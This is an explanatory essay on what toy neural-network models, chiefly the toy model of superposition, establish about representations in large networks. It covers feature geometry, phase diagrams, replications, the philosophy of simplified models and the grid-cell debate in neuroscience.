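# What toy-model results establish about representations learned by real neural networks

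## What is a toy model, and what would it have to show about a real network?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes its list from the previous one. Because people don't choose these weights individually, they don't know in advance what the intermediate lists represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. Large networks are hard to study directly, so researchers often begin with a toy model, a small network on synthetic or simplified data that is simple enough for them to describe its solution completely. They then use the results to draw conclusions about large trained networks such as language models, but how far those conclusions hold depends on exactly what the toy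 model showed.

### Activation vectors, features and interference

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. A vector of two numbers is a point in a plane, and a vector of m numbers is a point in a space of m dimensions. Real layers produce long vectors, with 768 numbers in the smallest version of the language model GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3 (Luisto, 2025, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*).

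A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "is in French" or "mentions a dog". Suppose a layer's activation vector has only two numbers, and the feature directions are (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for dogs. A text that is French with strength 2 and mentions a dog with strength 1 gives the activation vector (2, 1). We read a feature back by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 for French and 2×0 + 1×1 = 1 for dogs, which match the original strengths.

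If we add a third feature, "is about cooking", with the direction (0.6, 0.8), the cooking reading for the same text is 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 = 2, even though the text has nothing to do with cooking. This false reading is called interference, and it arises because the cooking direction overlaps with the other two. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. Each active feature adds to the cooking reading its value times its overlap with the cooking direction.

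Choosing a different third direction would not have removed the problem, because a plane holds at most two mutually perpendicular directions, and a space of m dimensions holds at most m. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives a short proof. Suppose a weighted sum of mutually perpendicular directions equals zero. Taking the dot product of that sum with any one of the directions eliminates every other term, so the weight on that direction must be zero. Since this is true for every direction, none is a combination of the others, and a space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions with that property.

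A space can hold far more directions if they only have to be *nearly* perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, Luisto generated 8,000 directions by computer with no overlap larger than 0.082, so the angle between any two is within about five degrees of a right angle. This depends on the high number of dimensions, since the same number of directions in 32 dimensions had a largest overlap of about 0.5. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes a classical result that d directions in m dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), which is about 0.034 for 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions.

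Small overlaps can still add up. With a largest overlap of 0.082, a dozen active features of strength 1 could in the worst case push the reading of an absent feature to almost 1, about what it would be if the feature were present. So it matters how many features are active at once, as well as how many directions fit. The number active depends on the activation probability p, the chance that a feature is nonzero on a given input. Features with a small p are called sparse.

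A network that has room for nearly perpendicular directions may not use it. Luisto compared the vectors that language models assign to individual words and word fragments, and found an average overlap of 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 model. Those vectors are probably mixtures of many features, so the measurement is weak evidence either way.

### Superposition

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using overlapping directions from which the features' values can still be read. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder, meaning a fixed procedure for reading the values, recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. Three features represented in a plane would not count if the decoder could not recover their values.

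The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and they get opposite directions, +1 and −1. The decoder uses a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. When only one feature is active, the reading for the other is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The scheme fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and the decoder reads both as absent. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, this happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs when p is 0.01. Shi and colleagues give the accuracy as R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the reading accounts for. At p = 0.01, R² is about 0.99. Without the ReLU it never gets above 0.5, however sparse the features, so a linear decoder can miss half of a feature's variation even when a slightly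 more complex decoder would recover almost all of it.

People often confuse superposition with polysemantic neurons. A neuron here is a single number in the activation vector, and it is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons are common. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation in only 5,203 cases.

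Superposition would explain why a neuron responds to several features, since with more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. But a rotation can have the same effect without superposition. If French is at (1, 0) and dog is at (0, 1), turning both by 45 degrees moves them to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and both neurons then respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and turning the axes back gives each feature its own neuron again. With superposition, no rotation can do this, because there are more features than axes.

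A network can be rotated because many layers have no special axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could scramble the axes of such a layer and undo the scrambling in the next set of weights without changing what the network computes. Applying a ReLU to each number does make the axes special, which encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Shi and colleagues also describe work in which several features landed on one neuron because of random starting weights, even though the layer had room for all of them. Chan still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemantic neurons in practice. That may well be right, but counting polysemantic neurons cannot show what caused them.

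### Why researchers use toys

To measure how features overlap in a real network, researchers would need a list of the features it represents, and nobody has that list. They have to infer the features from activation vectors with tools such as sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary), and these tools rely on assumptions about how the features are arranged. In a toy model, the experimenter creates the data and so knows the features. Each feature's direction is a column of weights, so the experimenter can compute every overlap. Elhage and colleagues give this as the reason they can study their toy models.

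The experimenter also decides how often each feature is active, which features occur together and what counts as an error, and a result may depend on any of these choices. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws a comparison with biology, where much research concentrates on a few well-studied species, and warns that work on small toy models risks encouraging methods that fail to generalise.

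### Three kinds of toy result

"A toy model shows that networks do X" can rest on three different pieces of work.

A *constructed solution* is a set of weights that somebody wrote down or proved to exist. A *calculated optimum* is an arrangement proved or computed to be the best under a stated objective. For example, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calculates how best to divide a toy model's limited dimensions among features, and finds that many features get either a whole dimension or nothing. The *outcome of training runs* is what training produces when it starts from random weights.

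Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 5 makes 3, has all three. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts the history. Gromov constructed weights for a network with one hidden layer in which each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, with about n/2 frequencies for a clock with n hours. Others later proved that this solution gives the largest possible margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. When trained, simple one-layer networks did learn about n/2 frequencies, but one-layer transformers (the architecture behind language models) learned far fewer, and different training settings led to different mechanisms. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) explicitly states that training need not discover waves just because they can represent modular addition.

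The phrase "natural solution" blurs these distinctions. It usually means an arrangement that is simple to describe and good, or best, under a stated objective, so it covers both constructions and calculated optima. Readers can easily take it to mean "what a network will naturally end up with", which is a claim about training. Elhage and colleagues use the phrase for hand-picked candidates. They name three natural ways to store two features in one dimension: keep only the first, keep only the second, or give them opposite directions. They then calculate which of the three has the lowest error, and separately train networks to compare. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the same case exactly, leaving out one term of the model, and found that the three candidates do not always include the optimum. When both features matter and are often active, the best weights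 can be nearly equal rather than opposite.

### Six claims

Constructions, calculations and training runs support the first four claims in the table below. The last two need evidence from a large network, which no toy result can supply.

| Claim about a structure | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Possible: some weights produce it and do the task | Weights written out, or a proof that they exist |
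| Optimal: nothing scores better under the stated objective | A calculation that covers all alternatives, not a few candidates |
| Reached: training arrives at it | Runs from many seeds (random starting points), counting the failures |
| Robust: it survives changed assumptions | The same runs with different data, objectives or architectures |
| Present: a large trained network has it | A measurement on that network, set against a null baseline such as an untrained network |
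| Used: the network's output depends on it | A causal intervention: change that part of the activation vector and check that the output changes as predicted |

Establishing one item on the list does not take you most of the way to the next, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer of two numbers records the suit of a playing card, with hearts at (1, 0), diamonds at (−1, 0), clubs at (0, 1) and spades at (0, −1), and a ReLU is applied to the reading for each suit. This arrangement, which we will call the cross, gives the correct suit when cards are shown one at a time, so the cross is possible.

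Whether the cross is optimal depends on the set-up. If we widen the layer to four numbers and deal two-card hands, the cross still fits, but a heart and a diamond cancel, so a hand containing both is read as empty. Using four perpendicular directions instead avoids all mistakes.

In the earlier case of two numbers and single cards, the cross makes no errors, so nothing can beat it, but training can still miss it. If each reading has an adjustable threshold, a run might start with the threshold for spades so high that no card clears it. The ReLU then outputs zero for spades on every card. Training works by small changes that lower the error, and no small change here moves that zero, so the run ends with a suboptimal arrangement that represents three suits and leaves out spades.

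Chan trained small networks on tasks such as taking absolute values, with enough neurons for a perfect solution in which each neuron has one function. Under many training settings, the networks got stuck at a low but nonzero error. Much wider networks reached zero error, but their neurons were polysemantic.

Suppose better starting points fix the card network, so that all of a hundred training runs reach the cross. If the deal then changes so that hearts and diamonds always arrive together, and clubs and spades do too, the cross reads every hand as empty, because the suits in each pair point in opposite directions and cancel. The arrangement without errors now points both red suits in the same direction and both black suits in a perpendicular one. Training can therefore reach an arrangement every time even though that arrangement fails when the data change.

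Even a cross that survived every such change might be missing from a large language model, which has thousands of spare dimensions and is trained on text where hearts and spades are often not card suits. If researchers did find the cross there, the model might still not use it to determine a card's colour. They could replace the hearts direction with the spades direction in the activation vector and find that the model still labels the card red, which would mean that later layers took the colour from somewhere else.

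This last gap has been the easiest to overlook, because reading a property off the activation vectors seems to show that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collect evidence against that inference in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. In one study, language models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. In another, how accurately a simple classifier could read a property off the activation vectors did not track how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour.

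## What did the toy model of superposition show?

When Elhage and colleagues began their work, they knew of no network in which anyone had unambiguously demonstrated superposition. It was mathematically possible, given the properties of nearly perpendicular directions. To see whether training would produce it, they built a network to compress a long list of features into a shorter activation vector and then recover the features from that vector.

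### The set-up

Each input x is a list of n made-up feature values. A feature is active with probability p, and its value is then drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is zero. In the basic version, the features are independent.

The network turns this list into an activation vector h with only m numbers, where m is smaller than n, by computing h = Wx. The table of weights W has one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction. The network then computes its output as

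x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Multiplying by Wᵀ produces the dot-product reading for every feature, and the bias b adds a trainable constant to each reading before the ReLU. Reading with the same directions used for writing was a design choice that makes it unambiguous which direction belongs to which feature.

Training minimises the sum over all features of I_i(x_i − x′_i)², which is the squared error weighted by importance. The importance I_i stands for how much a feature matters to some task. For example, floppy ears matter a lot in a network that tells dog breeds apart.

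Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear model, the same network without the ReLU. With 20 features of steadily decreasing importance and 5 dimensions, the linear model always gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As p fell, it began to store extra features, at first by arranging less important ones in opposite pairs. At very low p, all its features were in superposition. The pattern was much the same with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

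Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions, varying the probability p that each feature was nonzero. At p = 1, the network represented only two features, at right angles. At p = 0.2, it represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At p = 0.1, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### Why the ReLU makes the difference

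For the linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapted a formula from earlier work on linear networks. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

Σ I_i(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j(W_j · W_i)²,

where W_i is the direction of feature i and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as features get directions of length close to 1, so they call it feature benefit. The second sum is interference. It contains the *square* of each overlap, so a negative overlap costs as much as a positive one.

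If a linear model has one dimension for two equally important features, keeping only one feature gives a loss of 1, all of it from the missing feature. Storing both in opposite directions, +1 and −1, removes that loss but adds interference of 2, so the total loss rises to 2. More generally, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the linear model's loss.

With a ReLU, the sign of the overlap matters. Suppose only feature i is active, with value 1. The reading for another feature j is then W_j · W_i + b_j, and the correct answer is zero. If the reading is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, so negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active. When features are sparse enough, inputs with a single active feature account for most of the loss, because each additional active feature multiplies an input's probability by another factor of p.

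A small positive overlap is also harmless if a slightly negative bias pushes the reading below zero. The bias lowers the readings of active features too, which the trained networks offset with somewhat longer directions.

A space can hold only a limited number of features before interference between them must add to the loss. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlaps with each other, and m opposite pairs reach that limit. With more features than that, some overlaps must be positive. If we fix the number of stored features, make them equally important, give their directions length 1 and set the bias to zero, then feature benefit is constant, and the loss depends only on how the directions are spread over a sphere. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons confined to a sphere would arrange themselves if they repelled each other.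 They call the similarity vague. One difference is that electrons repel at any distance, while two feature directions stop interfering once they are 90 degrees apart.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, which can be worked out by hand, has two equally important features, one dimension and no bias, so W is a pair of numbers. Each feature is active with probability p, and its value when active is a random number between 0 and 1. The square of such a number averages 1/3, so a feature's squared value averages p/3 over all inputs.

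With W = (1, 0), the network reproduces the first feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the second. The expected loss is p/3.

With W = (1, −1), the network makes no error unless both features are active. Suppose their values are 0.8 and 0.3. Then h = 0.5, and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each output is too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. If the values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6. The two squared errors therefore add up to 1/3 on average, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

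Another option is to point both features the same way, with both weights equal to 1/√2. Both outputs are then the average of the two values, so each is off by half the difference between them. The expected loss is p/3 − p²/4.

| Activation probability | One feature kept, (1, 0) | Opposite pair, (1, −1) | Aligned pair, (1/√2, 1/√2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
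| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.098 |

For sparse features the opposite pair wins easily. Its loss equals that of the aligned pair at p = 4/7, or about 0.57, and above that the aligned pair is better. (Lengthening the opposite directions a little, which lowers their loss slightly, moves the crossing to about 0.58.)

McGrath found that the three "natural ways" omitted the aligned pair, and called this arrangement the "confused feature" regime. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised it could be a solution for uncorrelated features. The aligned pair isn't superposition in the sense used here, because the activation vector contains only the sum of the two values and no decoder could separate them.

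McGrath's calculation leaves out the bias, and without it the aligned pair beats dropping a feature. With a bias, a network that keeps only one feature can output the other's average value, p/2, instead of zero. Its loss then falls to p/3 − p²/4, the same as the aligned pair's. The two therefore tie in the full model, which makes the omission less damaging than it first looks.

### The phase diagram

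Elhage and colleagues next varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and p from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. They then mapped the settings at which the network ignores the second feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it the whole dimension. They call this map a phase diagram, by analogy with maps of ice, water and steam.

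The same arithmetic as above gives the rough shape of the map. If the second feature has importance I, ignoring it gives a loss of I·p/3, ignoring the first feature gives p/3, and the opposite pair gives (1 + I)·p²/6. When I is 0.1 or 10, the opposite pair is best only for p below about 0.18. When the features matter equally, it has a lower loss than both alternatives at every p below 1. Superposition therefore occupies a region that is widest where the features matter about equally and narrows towards both sides. The calculation is wrong in that widest part when p is high, because it leaves out the aligned pair, which has the lowest loss above p = 4/7.

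The best weights jump from one arrangement to another where two of these loss formulas cross, which is why Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. McGrath's exact solution shows that the jump results partly from comparing only fixed arrangements. Near the point where the three regions meet, the best weights change smoothly from one arrangement towards another, which explains why the map from the trained networks looks blurry there.

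"Toy Models of Superposition" makes the same map for three features in two dimensions, comparing four candidates. Each candidate either drops one feature or puts two in an opposite pair and gives the third its own dimension. The map leaves out the arrangement in which all three directions are 120 degrees apart. Elsewhere, the paper calls this triangle the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features, but when p is small, the triangle has a slightly higher loss than an opposite pair with a separate third feature. With no bias and directions of length 1, an input with two active features has an average loss of 1/8 in the triangle, and any of three pairs can be active, so the total is about 0.375p². In the other arrangement, only the opposite pair can interfere, and the total is p²/3.

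The triangle also shows how superposition can lose information. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) puts red, green and blue at the three corners. A dark red, with a third of full red and no green or blue, then has exactly the same activation vector as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can distinguish them. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours are ever present, because salmon needs all three.

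*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, a paper from Redwood Research, found that the phase diagram changes a lot with the activation function, the nonlinear step that the ReLU performs here. The paper studies a network that computes a weighted sum of the squares of its features. The same three outcomes appear, but sharing dimensions can lower the loss only if the features' kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, large values, so it is high for sparse features. For features that are spread evenly around zero when active, this condition is met when p is below 0.6. Superposition at low p therefore still occurs with a different task and activation function, but over a narrower region than in the original toy model.

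### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

The best-known result comes from a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues divided the number of dimensions by the number of features the network had stored, and plotted this ratio as the features became sparser. The ratio barely changed over a range of sparsities at 1 and again at 1/2, though they had expected a smooth decline. At 1/2, the features had formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions, with each pair sharing one dimension.

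To look at features individually, they defined a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it gets to itself:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)².

Here Ŵ_i is the direction of feature i rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has D = 1, and a feature that the network hasn't stored has D = 0. For each feature in an opposite pair, the denominator is 1 + 1, so D = 1/2.

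Each of the pentagon's five directions is 72 degrees from two of the others and 144 degrees from the other two. The cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, which gives D = 1/2.5 = 2/5, as expected for five features sharing two dimensions equally.

When they plotted the dimensionality of every feature, the points gathered at a handful of fractions, each of which belongs to a shape.

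| Shape | Features | Dimensions shared | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The square antiprism suggests that the comparison with electrons is apt, since eight electrons repelling each other on a sphere settle into that shape rather than the more obvious cube.

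A 30-dimensional space has room for many small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, where features from different shapes don't interfere. This explains why 3/5 is missing from the table. Five electrons on a sphere form a triangle with one point above it and one below. The triangle lies in a plane and the other two points lie on a line perpendicular to it, so the plot has points at 2/3 and 1/2, rather than the 3/5 each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally.

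The shapes distort when features differ from one another or are correlated. Elhage and colleagues made one feature in the five-feature pentagon rarer than the rest, and the other four directions moved towards it and took up some of its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

The fractions are tidy partly because the total dimensionality is limited. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* proves that the dimensionalities of all features can add up to at most m. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ran the toy model 3,200 times with 1,024 features, varying the number of dimensions from 16 to 512 and the sparsity over 50 levels. In nearly all runs the sum came very close to m, though it fell slightly further short when features were very sparse. They also prove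 that if the sum is exactly m, the features must divide into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, and each group must form a tight frame. In a tight frame, the directions are spread evenly enough that their squared overlaps with a vector of length 1 add up to the same number for every such vector in the subspace.

Every shape in the table is a tight frame, but so are many arrangements with no recognisable shape. Ivanov and colleagues note that the tight-frame condition determines the arrangement only for simplexes, such as the opposite pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron. In the Redwood network that sums squares, the features that share dimensions also use the whole budget, but they form one large group instead of small shapes. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* attributes the difference to the loss. Small groups let the lengths of the directions vary more freely,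 which helps in the original toy model but not in Redwood's. So a network can use the whole budget without forming pentagons, and whether they form depends on what the network has to do with its features.

Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the paper's authors, report in an accompanying note that even in the original toy model, the shapes often get clearer when the model has more features to represent in the available dimensions and when it trains for longer.

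### Neurons

In all these experiments the activation vector has no special axes, so they cannot show whether individual neurons respond to one feature or to several. To study that, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to h as well, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. For p above about 0.5, each neuron represented one feature, and the other five features were not represented. For p between about 0.2 and 0.5, three neurons represented one feature each, and the other two neurons shared three more features. For p below about 0.04, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

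Neurons with a single meaning and neurons with several can therefore exist side by side in one trained network, and sparsity affects the proportion of each. But Elhage and colleagues point out a serious weakness in this version. The additional ReLU doesn't help the network do its task, and if the network also has a bias in that layer, training makes the bias large enough to keep the ReLU from having an effect. Partly to avoid this problem, they turned to a network that computes absolute values.

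### What the authors expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues were more cautious than many who later cited their paper. They thought that superposition itself was likely to occur in real networks, along with the mixture of single-meaning and many-meaning neurons, and perhaps the link they had found with adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network). They were much less sure about the geometry and the learning dynamics, such as the sudden jumps in dimensionality during training. Some of the geometry struck them as "too elegant to be true", and they thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

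Later mathematical work supports this ranking. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied the same formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), for features that are either 0 or 1, and asked when the output is positive for exactly the active features. They prove that, with high probability, even randomly chosen directions achieve this for every input with up to roughly √(m/log n) active features. If the directions are spread more evenly and the active features are random, the number can rise to about m/log n. These results cover which features are active, not their exact values, and show only that suitable weights exist. Still, they mean that superposition doesn't require regular shapes such as pentagons or antiprisms. A large network could have a great deal of superposition and no such shapes, so failing to find them would be only weak evidence against superposition.

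### The replications

Elhage and colleagues sent an early draft to several researchers and published their comments with the paper. Working from the description and writing their own code, these researchers reproduced much of it:

- Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the basic results, the phase diagrams and the plot with flat stretches at 1 and 1/2.
- McGrath reproduced the basic results and the phase diagrams.
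- Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clustering of dimensionalities at particular fractions and the jumps during training, and found all this surprisingly easy.
- Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced some of the main graphs, using very small networks.
- Marius Hobbhahn of the University of Tübingen reproduced the basic results and the experiments with neurons.

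The replications are unusually good support for the claim that training reaches superposition in this set-up. They make a programming error or a lucky seed a very unlikely explanation. They also confirm the clustering at particular fractions, the result one would most suspect of being an accident. But they all share the original assumptions that features are independent, that the network has a single layer, and that its only task is to reproduce its input. If those assumptions are wrong for language models, more replications of the same kind would not reveal it.

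We learn more about how far the results extend from experiments that changed the setup, such as Redwood's tests of other activation functions. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer (Schiefer also co-wrote the original paper) reproduced several of the original results, then gave a modified toy network enough neurons to avoid mixing features and changed its starting weights and training method. Its neurons came to represent one feature each, in some cases with no apparent loss of performance.

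## Why should a simplified model count as evidence about a complicated one?

The five replications of the toy model of superposition leave little doubt about what small networks do with independent, made-up features, but they do not settle whether a language model does the same. Economists, ecologists and physicists have faced similar questions because they have long used models they know are false in most details, and philosophers of science have tried to work out what we can learn from such models.

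### How something could happen, and how it does

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A how-actually explanation gives the factors that actually produce a phenomenon, so its statements must be at least approximately true. A how-possibly explanation gives factors that *could* produce the phenomenon and leaves open whether they do.

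One example of a simplified model is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation. Agents of two colours start at random positions on a grid. An agent moves to a nearby empty spot if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the grid separates into areas of one colour, even though the agents would prefer to live in mixed ones. So segregation can arise without strongly racist attitudes. But the model leaves out income and education, and lets every agent move whenever it is dissatisfied, so it doesn't explain why Chicago is segregated.

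A model of the Earth's orbit that contains only the Sun and the Earth is also false. Unlike Schelling's model, it belongs to Newtonian mechanics, a well-confirmed theory that physicists can use to add the other planets and calculate a better orbit. Reutlinger and colleagues call such models embedded and models like Schelling's autonomous. They argue that an embedded model can explain how something actually happens if the theory justifies its simplifications. Some autonomous models, including Schelling's, are better read as explaining how something could happen.

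Toy neural networks are mostly autonomous, because nobody has a confirmed theory for calculating what happens to the pentagon of feature directions when English text replaces five independent features. Their one advantage over Schelling's agents is that they consist of the same parts as the large networks they model. Both compute dot products, apply functions such as the ReLU and learn through small changes to their weights. The toy differs mainly in its data, size and task, so if a toy result doesn't hold in a large network, we know where to look for the reason. We can't tell in advance how far off the result would be.

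A how-possibly explanation is still useful, because one working example refutes the claim that something is impossible. Schelling's model shows that segregation can arise without racism, and the toy model of superposition shows that training can produce more feature directions than dimensions. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez likewise argues that toy models can help us understand a system's possible configurations even when they don't map accurately onto it.

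### Changing the assumptions that are false

To show more than that a result is possible, modellers can check whether it survives when they change their assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that ecologists study a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trust the results the models share. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher Michael Weisberg later described this method, called robustness analysis, as a search for a result that several models share and for the common structure that produces it. If a real system has that structure and nothing interferes, the result will follow. Researchers still have to check whether the real system has the structure.

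Testing a result in more than one model helps only if modellers change the assumptions that are false of the target. Redwood's network had a different task and activation function from the earlier toy model. Sparse features still shared dimensions, but they did not form small shapes such as pentagons. This is a reason to expect superposition in large networks, but also to doubt that those shapes will appear in them.

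Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins in 1993 that if every model in a set is false, their agreement may reflect only a shared mistake. They are right, which is why Levins needed to specify that the models be independent.

### A calculation with made-up numbers

We can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much a toy result should change our minds. Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a probability of 0.3 that large networks have some structure. A toy model will show that structure with probability 0.9 if large networks have it and 0.6 if they don't. The second probability is high because the toy model's assumptions favour the structure. Seeing the structure in the toy model should then raise our probability from 0.3 to only about 0.39.

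Suppose the probability that large networks have a certain structure is 0.3, and that a toy model would show the structure with probability 0.9 if they have it and 0.6 if they don't. The probability that large networks have the structure and the toy model shows it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability that they lack it and the toy model still shows it is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the toy model does show the structure, the probability that large networks have it rises from 0.3 to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39.

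Suppose the toy model implies a prediction about a large network that has a 0.8 probability of coming true if the network has the structure and a 0.1 probability if it doesn't. If researchers confirm the prediction, the probability that the network has the structure rises to 0.84. The table lists three other possible results.

| Probability before | Result | Chance of this result if large networks have the structure | Chance if they don't | Probability after |
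|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Toy shows the structure | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 0.30 | Toy doesn't show it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.39 | Same toy shows it again with new seeds | about 1 | about 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.39 | Toy with a more realistic assumption still shows it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.39 | Prediction confirmed in a large network | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.84 |

When a toy model's assumptions favour a structure, failing to produce that structure is more informative than producing it. Replications are also easy to overcount. Someone who treated the original result and five replications as six independent pieces of evidence would reach a probability of 0.83 before anyone had tested a large network. That is almost as high as the probability after the test on a large network.

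The test on the large network would have raised the probability to 0.77 even without the toy model, so the toy model adds little to that figure. Its main contribution is the prediction, because a test that would succeed by chance only one time in ten is hard to design without a fairly specific idea of what to look for.

The most important number here is 0.6, the chance that the structure appears in the toy model even if large networks lack it. If it were 0.9, the toy result would provide no evidence about large networks. Nobody can measure this number directly, but researchers can estimate it roughly by varying the toy model's assumptions and seeing how easily the structure appears.

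### The dispute over grid cells

Neuroscientists have argued over the same question, with trained networks as the simplified model and the brain as the complicated one. In 2005, researchers reported cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, that fire when an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice covering the floor. These grid cells come in modules. The lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to each other. A popular explanation is that grid cells serve path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements.

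Several groups tested this by training networks to do path integration. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network (one that feeds its activation vector back into itself at each step) to take the velocity of a simulated animal and output the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds to a particular location. When they used ReLUs, which keep activity from going negative, many units became active at locations that formed a regular hexagonal lattice. They concluded that such grids arise in path-integrating networks "under simple biologically plausible constraints".

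Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) had already challenged earlier versions of this work in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, training method and form of output. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm in an arena 2.2 metres wide, but few developed anything like grid cells. This was true even though the researchers concentrated on settings that had produced grids before and counted a network as a possible success if even one unit passed the threshold.

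The results depended on the target output. Networks trained to output coordinates or simple bell-shaped place cells almost never developed grids. The targets that produced grids had a centre of excitation surrounded by a ring of inhibition. Subtracting a broad bump from a narrow one gives this shape, which is dominated by waves of about one length, and adding three such waves at equal angles produces a hexagonal lattice. The width of the target also set the spacing of the lattice, so the spacing wasn't a prediction about the brain. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells several fields of different sizes, as real ones often have, the networks tracked position equally well but the grids disappeared.

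They also found that the earlier papers described the targets as a difference of two bell curves, but the code used a slightly different formula. The published formula produced no grids. After they adjusted the relative heights of the curves to the range where grids should be possible, one of 1,086 runs did as well as runs using the code's formula. Two more runs with the same settings but different seeds did poorly.

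Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". In their theory, inhibitory surrounds and nonnegative activity are essential to grids. In their experiments, broad targets without a surround gave square lattices, a surround alone gave irregular patterns, and a surround with nonnegative activity gave hexagons.

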